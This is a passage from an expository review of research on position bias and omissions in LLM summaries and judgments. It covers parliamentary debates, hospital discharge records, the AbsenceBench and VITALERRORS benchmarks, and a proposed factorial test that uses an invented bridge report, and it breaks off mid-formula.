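*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) shows why a study of bias in summaries needs a reference. It used none, and instead compared summaries by four small or older models with each third of the source text. It counted a summary as biased if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle by more than 0.05. By this measure, 5.4% to 7.6% of summaries of Amazon reviews and 4.0% to 6.1% of summaries of broadcast interviews were biased. This assumes that every part of an interview deserves coverage. But the interviews came from MediaSum,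 whose reference summaries draw heavily on the opening of a programme, so some of the models' summaries may have been right to favour it.

Political debates give the opening no such privilege, at least if every speaker has an equal claim to representation. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 debates from the European Parliament, with 1,242 speeches. For each speaker, another model reconstructed the speech from the summary alone, and the researchers scored how close the reconstruction came to the original. They then fitted a curve to the scores:

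logit(score) = β₀ + β₁ · x + β₂ · x²

Here x is the speaker's place in the debate, from 0 for the first to 1 for the last, and a negative β₁ with a positive β₂ can produce a dip in the middle. They also tested summarising in steps. The model first summarised each speech, then drew together all the issues, positions, arguments and proposals separately, and combined these in a final summary. Their coefficients imply these scores:

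| Model and method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, all at once | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in steps | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Phi-4, all at once | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4, in steps | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, all at once | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, in steps | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Without summarising in steps, GPT-5 had the flattest curve across speaker positions. For Claude, summarising in steps improved the middle speakers' scores but worsened the first speaker's, so the method redistributed space as well as recovering lost content. For Phi-4 and Gemma3, a simpler version that went straight from summaries of single speeches to the final summary increased the preference for the last speakers, which disappeared only when the method also grouped content by theme.

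Cunningham and colleagues kept the speeches in their original order. The people who open and close a debate may have more to say, for instance because they present the proposal, so a good summary would give them more space. But the stepwise method changed the curve even though the speeches stayed the same, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation.

### What happens when the sources change places

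Reordering separates the two explanations. Suppose two summarisers each give 60% of a summary to the bridge report's section on the girder, which comes first. Someone then moves that section to the end:

| Summariser | Girder section first | Girder section last |
|---|---|---|
| Follows content | 60% | 60% |
| Follows position | 60% | 15% |

The two models are indistinguishable when the sections are in their original order. After the girder section is moved, the first model still covers the girder, while the second covers the section that took its place. A real model may do some of both, and the change in the girder's share of the summary measures the position bias. Averaging over several orders, with each section taking each place equally often, prevents one unusually important section from distorting the result.

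Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, tested the effect of input order on summaries of news about abortion. Each of 40 sets contained one article in favour of abortion rights, one against and one neutral, all of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to represent all sides fairly and summarised each set in all six possible article orders. Ma then measured how similar each summary was to each article.

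An article scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher on BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, when it came first than when it came second or third. Scores for the second and third positions did not differ, so there was no dip in the middle. A measure of shared word sequences and a measure of factual support showed no significant effect of position.

That is a small effect from one model on one topic. The statistical test may have missed an effect, because it treated the scores as unrelated even though each article appeared in all six orders. Comparing each article with itself across orders would remove the large differences between articles and make the test more sensitive. Yang and colleagues, who also shuffled their sources, found a much stronger preference for the first source in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but they used a different measure and did not match length.

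Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, tested nine models that accept video, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models received two or four short clips and had to write a summary of each. The researchers rotated the clips so that every clip took every place once, and measured coverage, the share of a human reference summary that the model's summary included. For four clips with coverage C₁ to C₄, they calculated two figures:

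directional bias = (−C₁ − C₂/3 + C₃/3 + C₄) / (C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄)

middle gap = (C₂ + C₃)/2 − (C₁ + C₄)/2

Directional bias is negative when the model favours early clips and positive when it favours late ones. If coverage from start to end is 0.50, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.50, the directional bias is zero because the two ends cancel, while the middle gap is −0.10. InternVL3.5-14B showed a milder form of this pattern on short leisure clips, with a directional bias of 0.07% and a middle gap of −2.65 points.

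The models did not consistently favour the first or last clip. With two short clips of household activities, GPT-5.4 favoured the first by 15% and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured the second by 18%. With slightly longer clips of the same kind, both preferences nearly disappeared. Each setting had only 27 groups of clips, so some of the large values may be due to chance. The middle gap was more often negative than positive, but usually by less than 4 points.

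Asking for longer summaries did not remove the middle gap. On longer household clips, the gap was −2.3 points when the prompt asked for two sentences per clip, −2.5 for four and −4.2 for six. A very short summary leaves out detail everywhere, which can hide the gap. In four of the six sets of videos, when the prompt allowed the most sentences instead of the fewest, coverage rose less for the middle clips than for those at the ends.

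Separate articles, speeches and clips can be reordered without changing their content because each makes sense alone. Moving the paragraphs of a court ruling or the speeches in a debate can change the content too, since later paragraphs refer back to earlier ones and a reply loses its meaning before the speech it answers. Using position to judge importance is also not always a fault in such texts. *OmitEHR* (2026), which learns the salience of sentences in hospital records, uses a sentence's place in the note as one of its inputs.

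### Instructions to attend equally

Cunningham and colleagues tried to reduce models' bias towards certain positions in the input by adding the instruction "You must give equal attention to all speakers in your summary", but none of the five models showed a significant change in this bias. Xu, Wu and Chang tried a similar instruction with two video models. One of them covered cooking clips more evenly, but partly because its summaries of the first and last clips got worse.

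Breaking up the task worked better in both studies. When Xu, Wu and Chang showed InternVL3.5-14B all four clips but asked for one summary at a time, coverage at the weakest position rose by 2.9 points. The summaries also became longer. With two clips, the same change lowered coverage there by 4.1 points.

Length itself seems to make selection harder. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) divided scientific papers into three groups by length and compared human and model summaries. The human summaries' lead in informativeness grew from 0.18 points for the shortest papers to 0.54 for the longest. The comparison did not move content within the papers, so it does not show how much of the growth comes from position.

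Equal attention to every page would be a poor aim in summarising the bridge report, where five chapters discuss paint and one sentence mentions the crack. A summariser that divided fifty words equally among the pages would have little more than one word for page 19. Equal attention is more reasonable for members of a parliament, because each represents voters.

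## Finding what a summary of a hospital record left out

A doctor's summary of a hospital stay shows what someone who knew the case thought was worth keeping. *OmitEHR*, a system that Stanford researchers described in November 2026, learns from these decisions what an AI summary should contain. Its evidence covers what clinicians included in their summaries and what the AI included in its own. Position, length and repetition were poor predictors of what clinicians included, but the words of a sentence predicted it fairly well. However, the clinicians' summaries also have gaps, and clinicians often disagree about what counts as an omission.

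### How often AI summaries leave something out

Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, analysed ten physicians' comments on 147 AI summaries of patient charts. The physicians pointed out 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations (statements the record does not support). One summary left out a patient's evaluation for a kidney transplant, even though the evaluation appeared in a note the tool had summarised. The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens, so in some cases it never received the relevant notes. The physicians commented freely and did not search each chart for gaps, so they may have missed some omissions.

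In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had physicians check GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits section by section. They found that 47% of the summaries omitted relevant information and 42% contained a hallucination. In 15 cases GPT-4 made up text for a passage redacted for privacy, so it might have hallucinated less on ordinary records. Most errors were minor, with an average potential for harm of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7, but a reviewer judged that two omissions could lead to permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had called a stroke alert, and another left out the pressure measured in a patient's eye.

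More recent tools still omit information. MacKenzie, in *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*, reports that doctors who gave feedback on 100 summaries found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study in a Dutch hospital, eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing whether AI or a physician had written each one. The AI summaries scored 4.5 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 5.0 for the physicians' summaries, and both scored 5.0 for correctness.

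Physicians' summaries contain errors too. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared the two kinds of summary for 100 hospital stays. According to the urgent-care journal JUCM, the AI summaries averaged 2.91 errors each and the physicians' summaries averaged 1.82.

### Learning importance from past summaries

To check for hallucinations, a reviewer can compare each sentence of a summary with the record. An omission leaves no sentence to check, so the reviewer has to decide what matters in the record and then look for it in the summary. *OmitEHR* handles these as two separate steps:

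1. The researchers collected 5,000 internal medicine admissions at one academic hospital. For each, they took all the notes from the stay and the "brief hospital course", the part of the discharge summary in which a clinician describes what happened.
2. GPT-5-mini compared 2.9 million sentences from the notes with the clinicians' summaries. It labelled a sentence 2 if the summary stated its content directly, 1 if the sentence supported a claim in the summary but added some detail, and 0 otherwise. The shares were 5.9%, 30.5% and 63.5%.
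3. The researchers trained a small language model to predict from the notes alone whether a sentence had label 1 or 2.
4. For a new patient, the trained model ranks every sentence in the notes. A judge model then checks whether the AI summary covers the top 100.

Written as definitions, with s for a sentence and B for the AI summary:

salience(s) = P(label of s is 1 or 2, given the whole record)

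coverage(s, B) = 0, 1 or 2, on the same scale, for B instead of the clinician's summary

candidate omissions = the 100 sentences with the highest salience, minus those with coverage 1 or 2

Salience here is a prediction of the clinicians' observed salience. It is a good measure of importance only if the clinicians chose well.

In the following invented example, the system checks the top three sentences instead of the top 100:

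| Sentence in the notes | Salience | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started antibiotics for pneumonia | 0.91 | 2 | Covered |
| Kidney transplant evaluation under way | 0.78 | 0 | Flagged |
| Needed two litres of oxygen until day 3 | 0.64 | 1 | Covered indirectly |
| Walked without help before admission | 0.12 | 0 | Not checked |

The summary also omits the last sentence, but the system does not flag it because clinicians rarely included such information in the past.

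This design also limits the cost, because the judge model checks at most 100 sentences, however long the record is, instead of rating every sentence. Checking one summary took 17.7 to 19.5 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13, about a sixth of the cost of using a judge model for both steps.

### Structure, words and the learned model compared

The researchers tested several ways of ranking sentences on 750 admissions that they had kept out of training. Three rankings used a single structural feature: the sentence's position in the record, its length, or how often the same sentence recurred. Others used only its vocabulary. A prompted judge, GPT-5-mini, estimated the probability that a physician would include each sentence. The table gives the AUC for separating included from excluded sentences within an admission, where 0.5 is again chance, and the share of included sentences among the top 100:

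| Basis of the ranking | AUC | Included sentences in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 0.506 | 29.2% |
| Position | 0.537 | 31.3% |
| Length | 0.593 | 36.0% |
| Vocabulary (best of four models) | 0.767 | 47.6% |
| Prompted judge | 0.806 | 51.9% |
| Learned model, one sentence at a time | 0.825 | 51.9% |
| Learned model, with the rest of the record | 0.828 | 52.2% |

Repetition was hardly better than chance, and position was only slightly better. Length was the best of the three cues, perhaps because a longer sentence contains more that a summary could mention. In *MedPAIR*, Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in exam-style patient cases. The sentences that physician trainees considered highly relevant averaged 21.2 words, and the others averaged 15.4.

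The large improvement comes from adding vocabulary. The words in a clinical sentence mostly name diseases, drugs and test results, so they largely carry information about content. Reading the sentence in the context of the whole record added only 0.003 to the learned model's AUC, so most of what the model could predict was apparent from the sentence itself and a few facts about its position.

These results show that none of the three features is enough to identify what clinicians include, but structure may still matter. A ranking by position could score close to 0.5 even if the included sentences clustered at both ends of the record. The repetition test counted only recurring sentences, so it missed facts repeated in other words. Every version of the learned model receives structural information as well as the text, including the sentence's position, length, number of repetitions and the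 heading above it. The researchers did not train a version without these features for the comparison, so the features' contribution is unclear.

The scores also do not measure the effect of surface cues, because the researchers compared different sentences in different places instead of moving or repeating the same sentence.

The top 100 contained only about half of the included sentences, partly because an average admission had about 219 of them (those with label 1 or 2). When the researchers retrained the model to predict only directly stated content, about 34 sentences per admission, its top 100 contained 78.5% of those sentences.

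The learned model's small lead over the prompted judge is doubtful, because GPT-5-mini produced the labels used to train and test the learned model. On 300 sentences labelled by clinicians, the judge scored 0.857 and the learned model 0.820, a difference that could be due to chance. The learned model scored higher at predicting what clinicians stated directly, with an AUC of 0.846 compared with 0.691 for the judge. This difference was not statistically significant either, but the learned model did have a significant advantage on a related measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

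The case against prompted judges therefore depends on what the judges have to predict. Hao and colleagues found that the sentences models treated as most relevant matched the trainees' choices at most 65.9% of the time. The models sometimes focused on an extreme laboratory value that had no bearing on the question. But the four models they tested are now old, and answering an exam question has a different purpose from summarising a hospital stay.

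### The blinded review

A better test is whether clinicians agree that the flagged sentences belong in the summary. The *OmitEHR* researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write summaries for 25 of the test admissions. Two clinicians then reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions from the learned model and the ten from the prompted judge, without knowing which system had produced them. They confirmed these numbers:

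| | Learned model | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician, per summary | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Confirmed by both clinicians, per summary | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Summaries with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

The learned model's advantage was much clearer here than on the clinicians' labels. One possible reason is that GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro rank information similarly, as Trienes and colleagues found for many larger models. Gemini's summary would already cover most of what the judge ranked highest, so the judge's remaining candidates would be weaker. A model trained on clinicians' choices might be better at finding what language models tend to leave out. The learned model had no advantage when only the top candidate was considered. At least one clinician confirmed its top candidate for 12 summaries and the judge's for 13.

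The absolute numbers are less certain than the difference between the systems. Reviewers saw an AI-generated explanation with each candidate, and the prompt for that explanation asked for information that the summary did not state. This could have made them more willing to confirm an omission. Including sentences that the summary clearly covered would have shown how often the clinicians confirmed a candidate by mistake, but the review had none. The count is also of sentences, so an event described in different words in two sentences may be counted twice.

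Clinicians who rejected one of the learned model's candidates usually said it was not important enough. At least one clinician gave this reason for 146 of the 179 candidates that either of them rejected, and for 66 at least one said that the summary already covered the content. The model therefore made more errors in judging importance than in checking coverage.

The review also can't show how many omissions the system missed, because clinicians would have had to read entire records, at about 580 sentences per admission, to find them. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) used prompted judges for both importance and coverage, and set the thresholds so that, on average, no more than 15% of a document's omissions should go unflagged. This meant flagging 29% of the source sentences for short doctor–patient conversations. For one hospital's discharge records, which averaged 359 sentences,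 it meant flagging 66%, so a clinician would still have to read most of the record.

Flags can still help clinicians find omissions. In a small trial with three clinicians and 75 reviews, Bedi and colleagues found that clinicians without flags noticed 50.4% of the omissions. With flags, the clinician or the system caught 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. GPT-5 had identified the omissions with the help of a human summary, so the percentages depend on GPT-5's judgment of importance.

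### How reliable the clinicians' standard is

Two clinicians checked the training labels by judging whether the clinician-written summary covered each of 300 sentences. They agreed on 81% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.65 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). GPT-5-mini's kappa was 0.45 with one clinician and 0.41 with the other. The two clinicians agreed with each other but not with GPT-5-mini on 58 sentences. A third annotator, who did not know which labels were GPT-5-mini's, chose the same label as GPT-5-mini for 26 of them, so many of the disagreements seem to concern borderline cases.

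These figures measure agreement about coverage, which should be easier to judge than importance. In the blinded review, the clinicians had to decide whether an omission mattered, and their kappa was 0.43 for the learned model's candidates and 0.18 for the judge's. Experts in other fields disagree at least as much about what belongs in a summary.

Disagreement between clinicians can change how safe a system appears. Bedi and colleagues applied the same thresholds to 15 short encounter notes labelled by two clinicians. The system missed an average of 6.7% of the omissions by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's.

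Written criteria seem to help language models agree on how serious an omission is. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had models grade the seriousness of losing particular clinical facts. Two models without a rubric had an agreement (kappa) of 0.18, while two models that used one reached 0.66. The second pair came from different developers and graded a larger set of facts, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference.

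Past summaries can be incomplete even if everyone agrees on what they contain. In *CareTransition-Audit* (Dasula, Desikan and colleagues, 2026), a clinician checked 50 human-written discharge summaries against a list of 46 questions and rated them 79.0% complete on average. The list covers the whole discharge summary, including details that would not belong in the account of the hospital stay, and it comes from one clinician's reading of one hospital's records. Still, Fox and colleagues also found gaps when they compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one significant discrepancy. The notes came from two collections, and in the larger one, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies.

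Random omissions in past summaries do little damage to a model trained on them, but the model learns habitual omissions as if they were sound judgments. Suppose clinicians should always mention a new heart rhythm problem but forget it in one summary out of five. A model that learns this rate perfectly will predict a 0.8 probability of inclusion, which still ranks the problem near the top. If clinicians leave out the patient's ability to walk before admission in nine summaries out of ten, the predicted probability will be 0.1, and the system will almost never flag its absence.

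How likely a summary is to include a detail also differs from how much harm omitting it could cause. A routine antibiotic may appear in more summaries than an eye pressure reading, even if the reading matters more for a particular patient. Weighting omissions by their consequences would require a separate judgment that past summaries do not contain.

### Noticing a gap when importance plays no part

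Language models can struggle to find missing text even when they do not have to decide what matters. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a prompt containing an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. Every omission counted equally, so the task tested whether models could find omissions.

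Models are scored by F1, which is high only if a model lists most of the missing lines and few others. Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning had the best average, 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6%. GPT-4o scored 42.0%. No model scored above 40.0% on code.

Models found added lines much more easily than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into poems, three models scored about 99.5%. The same models scored 73.5%, 30.2% and 32.8% when asked to find missing lines. The comparison somewhat favours insertions, because a line about Harry Potter stands out in a poem even without the original. But marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average. Fu and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty with gaps because a missing line leaves no token for the attention mechanism to attend to.

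The leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* lists only the 14 models from 2025, all much older than today's leading models. The closest newer evidence comes from Fox and colleagues, who work for an AI evaluation company. In August 2026 they published 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a correct note and a copy containing one error. Judge models read the transcript of the consultation and scored both notes. Eight versions of the judge scored the correct note higher in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Ties count as half, and chance is 50%.

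The importance of the missing fact made only a modest difference. The best of the eight judges ranked the complete note higher in 68% of pairs when the missing fact was critical and 57% when it was minor. These judges answered without extended reasoning, but a Gemini model that did reason showed the same gap between additions and omissions. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) also found that judges were close to chance at separating complete from incomplete answers by medical chatbots, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.56 on one dataset.

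Asking the judges to look for omissions, changing the scoring, and averaging several verdicts did little to help. The judges improved when Fox and colleagues had them first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether the note contained each one. One version detected 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another, which did both steps in a single prompt with extended reasoning, detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

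*OmitEHR* changes the question in the same way. Its judge model receives a specific sentence from a list and checks whether the summary covers it, so it never has to work out what is missing. The model doesn't check facts that are not on the list, so the list has to contain what matters. Even a good list may not be enough when a note mentions the same fact twice. Both of Fox and colleagues' methods failed when one mention was missing and another remained, for example when a diagnosis still relied on an examination finding that the note no longer recorded.

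## How to test whether a judgment follows content

The hospital experiments could not separate the effect of a sentence's content from the effect of its position. A factorial test can separate the effects of content and a cue by varying each independently and trying every combination. Anyone with access to a chatbot can run a small test of this kind on a single document. For longer answers with dozens of claims, researchers have built measures that give more weight to errors in important facts.

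### A test with eight versions of one report

For example, an official reading a twenty-paragraph bridge report might have to close the bridge to lorries if a crack in the main girder is longer than 10 millimetres. One version of the report contains the sentence "A crack in a weld of the main girder appears to have grown from 4 to 11 millimetres." Another has "A crack in the paint of the handrail appears to have grown from 4 to 11 millimetres." The sentences have the same numbers and differ in length by one word, but only the girder crack changes the decision.

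In the starting version, the sentence appears once, in the tenth paragraph, with the hedge "appears". Three further versions each change one cue. The first moves the sentence to the opening paragraph, the second repeats it in the eighth and twelfth paragraphs, and the third replaces "appears to have grown" with "has definitely grown". With two findings, this makes eight versions. The model reads each one in a new conversation, together with the official's rule, and rates the importance of the finding for the decision from 0 to 10. These ratings are invented:

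| Version | Crack in the girder | Crack in the handrail paint |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version (middle, once, hedged) | 6 | 3 |
| Opening paragraph | 9 | 4 |
| Three times | 7 | 7 |
| Assertive | 8 | 5 |

For each cue, let G₁ and G₀ be the ratings of the girder finding with and without the change, and H₁ and H₀ those of the handrail finding. Keeping the signs, the effects are

content effect = [(G₁ − H₁) + (G₀ − H₀)] / 2

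cue effect = [(G₁ − G₀) + (H₁ − H₀)] / 2

interaction = (G₁ − H₁) − (G₀ − H₀)

The interaction is the amount by which the cue widens or narrows the gap between the two findings. For position, the content effect is (5 + 3) / 2 = 4, the cue effect is (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, and the interaction is 5 − 3 = 2. All three cues give:

| Cue | Content effect | Cue effect | Interaction | G₀ − H₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
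| Position | 4.0 | 2.0 | +2.0 | +2 |
| Repetition | 1.5 | 2.5 | −3.0 | −1 |
| Tone | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | +1 |

The last column shows the hardest case for the model, where the cue favours the finding that doesn't matter. Its value always equals the content effect minus the cue effect, whatever the interaction, so the model ranks the two findings wrongly exactly when the cue effect is larger. Here this happens only with repetition, where a handrail finding that appears three times scores 7 and a girder finding that appears once scores 6.

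A cue can affect the two findings differently, so the test needs to apply each cue to both. Repetition raised the girder finding by 1 point and the handrail finding by 4. An experimenter who had repeated only the girder finding would have concluded that repetition hardly affects this model. Position has the opposite pattern, since the model distinguishes the two findings less well in the middle of the report than at the start. Assertive wording adds 2 points to each finding, so the gap between them stays the same.

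Some interactions come from the rating scale. A finding rated 9 out of 10 can rise by only one point, so a cue may seem to have little effect on it. Findings rated near the middle of the scale have room to move in both directions.

Ratings also vary by chance. If the ratings of each version have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, nine runs per version give the content and cue effects a standard error of 0.5 each and the interaction a standard error of 1.0. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the others takes four times as many runs. Extra runs on one report reduce only the randomness in the model's answers, so a conclusion about reports in general needs several reports and several pairs of findings. Crossing all three cues with one another would take 16 versions, but it would show whether cues strengthen each other, for example whether repetition raises the rating more when the first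 mention is in the opening paragraph.

### Why stability is not enough

An invariance test, such as the swap test for judge models, changes a surface cue and checks that the judgment stays the same. A model that rated every finding 5 without reading the report would pass, because all its cue effects would be zero. Its content effect would also be zero, but an invariance test doesn't measure that. A useful judge needs a content effect in the right direction as well as small cue effects.

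Even a large content effect can come from surface cues. A model might rate the girder finding highly because words such as "girder" and "weld" usually appear in alarming sentences. To check this, the experimenter can leave the report unchanged and change the reader to a contractor who is pricing the repainting. The handrail finding should now score higher than the girder finding. Since the wording is the same for both readers, no surface cue in the report can explain the reversal. A model that still rates the girder finding higher is responding to the topic of the sentence rather than the reader's purpose.

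### Confounds and how to control them

A confound is a second difference between two versions that could explain the result. Repetition, for example, also makes a document longer. In the bridge test, the versions without repetition should have neutral sentences in the eighth and twelfth paragraphs, so that every version has the same number of words.

Length is harder to control because elaborating on an answer easily adds information. The experimenter can list the claims in both versions and discard any pair in which one version contains a claim that the other lacks. The experimenter can also write a third version, with the same number of extra words on an irrelevant subject, to measure the effect of length without useful content.

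Repetition can also suggest corroboration, as if a second engineer had measured the crack. Opening each copy with "As noted in paragraph 10" rules this out, but still suggests that the inspector wanted to stress the point. A note that a formatting error duplicated the sentence rules out both readings. Another version should report an actual second measurement. The model should become more confident that the crack exceeds 10 millimetres after reading the second measurement, but not after reading the copies. Asking about probability and importance in separate conversations keeps one answer from affecting the other.

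Changes of tone often change the meaning. "Appears to have grown" expresses some doubt about the measurement on which the official's decision depends. One remedy is to give the margin of error in every version, for example "11 millimetres, accurate to half a millimetre", so that the hedge adds little doubt. People who don't know the purpose of the experiment can then each read one version and estimate the probability that the crack is longer than 10 millimetres. If their estimates differ between the hedged and assertive versions, the edit has changed the meaning as well as the tone.

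Moving a sentence can also change its meaning, so the test sentence should make sense on its own.

The last confound is bias in the model used to build the test. Researchers often use a model to write the versions, decide which finding matters and grade the results. If that model shares the bias under study, it may accept a biased judgment as correct. The official's rule avoids much of this problem because it fixes the right answer before any model processes the report. Where no such rule exists, people can write the answer key and check a sample of the edits without knowing which version is which. Using a model from another developer is a weaker safeguard, since large models tend to select similar content when they summarise.

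### Measuring behaviour as well as ratings

A rating measures only stated salience, which matches a model's selections only loosely. To measure observed salience, the experimenter can have the model write a fifty-word summary of each of the same eight versions for the official, then count how often the summaries include the finding about the crack. The model needs to write the summary and give the rating in separate conversations, because asking it to rate the crack draws its attention to the crack.

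Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the girder finding appears in 19 of 20 summaries when it is in the opening paragraph and in 11 of 20 when it is in the middle. The handrail finding appears in 4 and 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the content effect is 0.625 and the cue effect is 0.275, so the model mostly selects the right finding. But when the crack is reported in the middle, 9 of 20 summaries omit it, and an official who reads one of those might let lorries cross. The ratings could not show these omissions, because the model rated the girder finding above the handrail finding in the same position.

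A third measurement is the model's decision. If the experimenter asks whether lorries may cross, without mentioning any crack, the correct answer is no in all four girder versions. A model might mention the crack in its summary but fail to apply the rule, or apply the rule but leave the crack out of its summary.

### When one wrong fact spoils the answer

In the bridge test, the experimenter knows in advance which sentence matters. An ordinary answer from a chatbot contains many claims, and the usual way to check its accuracy is to split it into single claims and test each one against a reliable source. Two measures summarise the result:

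precision = supported claims / all claims in the answer

recall = required facts that the answer contains / all required facts

Both count every claim or fact equally. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces VITALERRORS, a benchmark that tests whether such measures detect an error in the most important fact. Its 6,733 queries come from six existing collections. About 3,000 have a single answer, such as the number of planets in the solar system, and the rest are open-ended, such as a request for a biography.

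OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a paragraph answering each query. It then made two altered copies, one that omitted the most important piece of information and one that falsified it, with as few other changes as possible. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, the falsified copy changes "Apache" to "Sioux" in the opening sentence, and the other copy drops that sentence.

Ordinary precision changes little when one claim is made false, because each answer contains many claims. The original answers to single-answer queries contained 22.4 claims on average, so making one claim false should lower precision by about 4.5 percentage points. The observed drop was 6 points. An omission is even harder to detect, because removing a supported claim lowers both the numerator and the denominator. If 18 of 22 claims are supported, precision is 82%. Deleting one supported claim leaves 17 of 21, or 81%.

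Recall can detect omissions, but each omitted fact is one of many. Wanner and colleagues call the required facts nuggets, and GPT-4o extracted an average of 12.1 per single-answer query from reference documents. Omitting one should therefore lower recall by about 8 points, and the observed drop was 8.6.

The VITAL measures add a judgment of importance. GPT-4o reads the query and the claims in an answer, ranks the claims by importance without considering whether they are correct, and labels each one vital, okay or less important. The nuggets have similar labels. VITAL precision and VITAL recall then apply the same formulas to the vital items only. Two further measures flag a whole answer if any vital claim lacks support or if any vital nugget is missing. The results for single-answer queries, in per cent, were:

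| Measure | Original answer | Key fact omitted | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary precision | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| VITAL precision | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Ordinary recall | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| VITAL recall | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Answers flagged for an unsupported vital claim | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |
| Answers flagged for a missing vital nugget | 54.3 | 68.1 | 68.5 |

A false key fact lowers VITAL precision by 24 points, four times the drop in ordinary precision. The drop is larger mainly because VITAL precision is calculated over fewer claims. Answers averaged 4.3 vital claims, so one false vital claim lowers the score by about 23 points. Answers to open-ended queries averaged 11.3 vital claims, and their VITAL precision fell by only 7 points, compared with 5 for ordinary precision. When so many claims are labeled vital, the label does little to identify the most important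 one.

The flags catch nearly 90% of the false single-answer responses, but they also mark 45% of the originals. Some of the originals probably contain real errors, and others may contain true claims that the reference documents don't mention. Long answers make false alarms more likely. An answer with 11 vital claims, each with an independent 5% chance of failing the check, would be flagged 43% of the time. For open-ended queries, the flag for missing nuggets is almost useless because it marks 87% of the originals and 91% of the answers with an omission.

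The edits in VITALERRORS were less minimal than the design intended. Versions with an omission had 16.9 claims instead of 22.4 for single-answer queries, and 20.0 instead of 29.0 for open-ended ones, so part of the fall in recall may be due to shorter answers. A fairer comparison would remove an equally long passage about something minor. A factorial test needs errors in both key and minor facts, but VITALERRORS has no versions with minor errors. It shows that the VITAL measures react more to errors in key facts, but not how much of that reaction is specific to importance.

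### A model that labels importance

In VITALERRORS, GPT-4o wrote the answers, chose the fact to remove or falsify, labelled the claims and graded the results. If it picks the wrong fact as most important, it will alter that fact and then label it vital, and the VITAL measure will seem to work. Wanner and colleagues see no reason to expect another model to give a different result, and they acknowledge that the labels could reinforce a model's biases about what matters. Their experiment cannot measure this risk, because it has no human importance labels to compare with GPT-4o's.

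Position makes the problem worse because GPT-4o usually answered the question near the start of its paragraph, so the falsified claims were also near the start. In the false answers to single-answer queries, precision was only about 60% over the first few claims and rose as later claims were added. A labeller that marked the first claims as vital might therefore do well on this benchmark. In at least one published example, though, GPT-4o labelled the opening claim, that something is a song, as less important and chose later claims that answered the question. Shuffling the claims before labelling would measure the effect of position directly, and a baseline that used only position, like the structural rankings of hospital notes, would show how much the labels add beyond position.

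GPT-4o also seems to label claims vital too readily. After it had removed the key fact from a single-answer response, an average of 3.6 vital claims remained. Either the response still contained the key information in different wording, or GPT-4o had labelled some claims vital that do not answer the question.

Labels based on a decision rule or on the judgment of people who need the answer would avoid much of this circularity. People could quickly check the labels for queries with one correct answer. Wanner and colleagues point out that, for biographies, nobody has established whether an occupation matters more than an achievement or a birthplace. Labelers would first have to decide that based on the purpose of the answer.

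### Recall with graded importance

A vital label gives every fact in the category the same weight. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, use graded weights instead. They retrieve documents about a question, have a model extract single facts from them, and merge facts that say nearly the same thing. A judge model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly it helps to answer the question, and for salience, meaning how much the answer would suffer without it. Both ratings are forms of stated salience. With r and s for the two ratings, the weight of a fact is

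importance = α · (r − 1)/4 + β · (s − 1)/4

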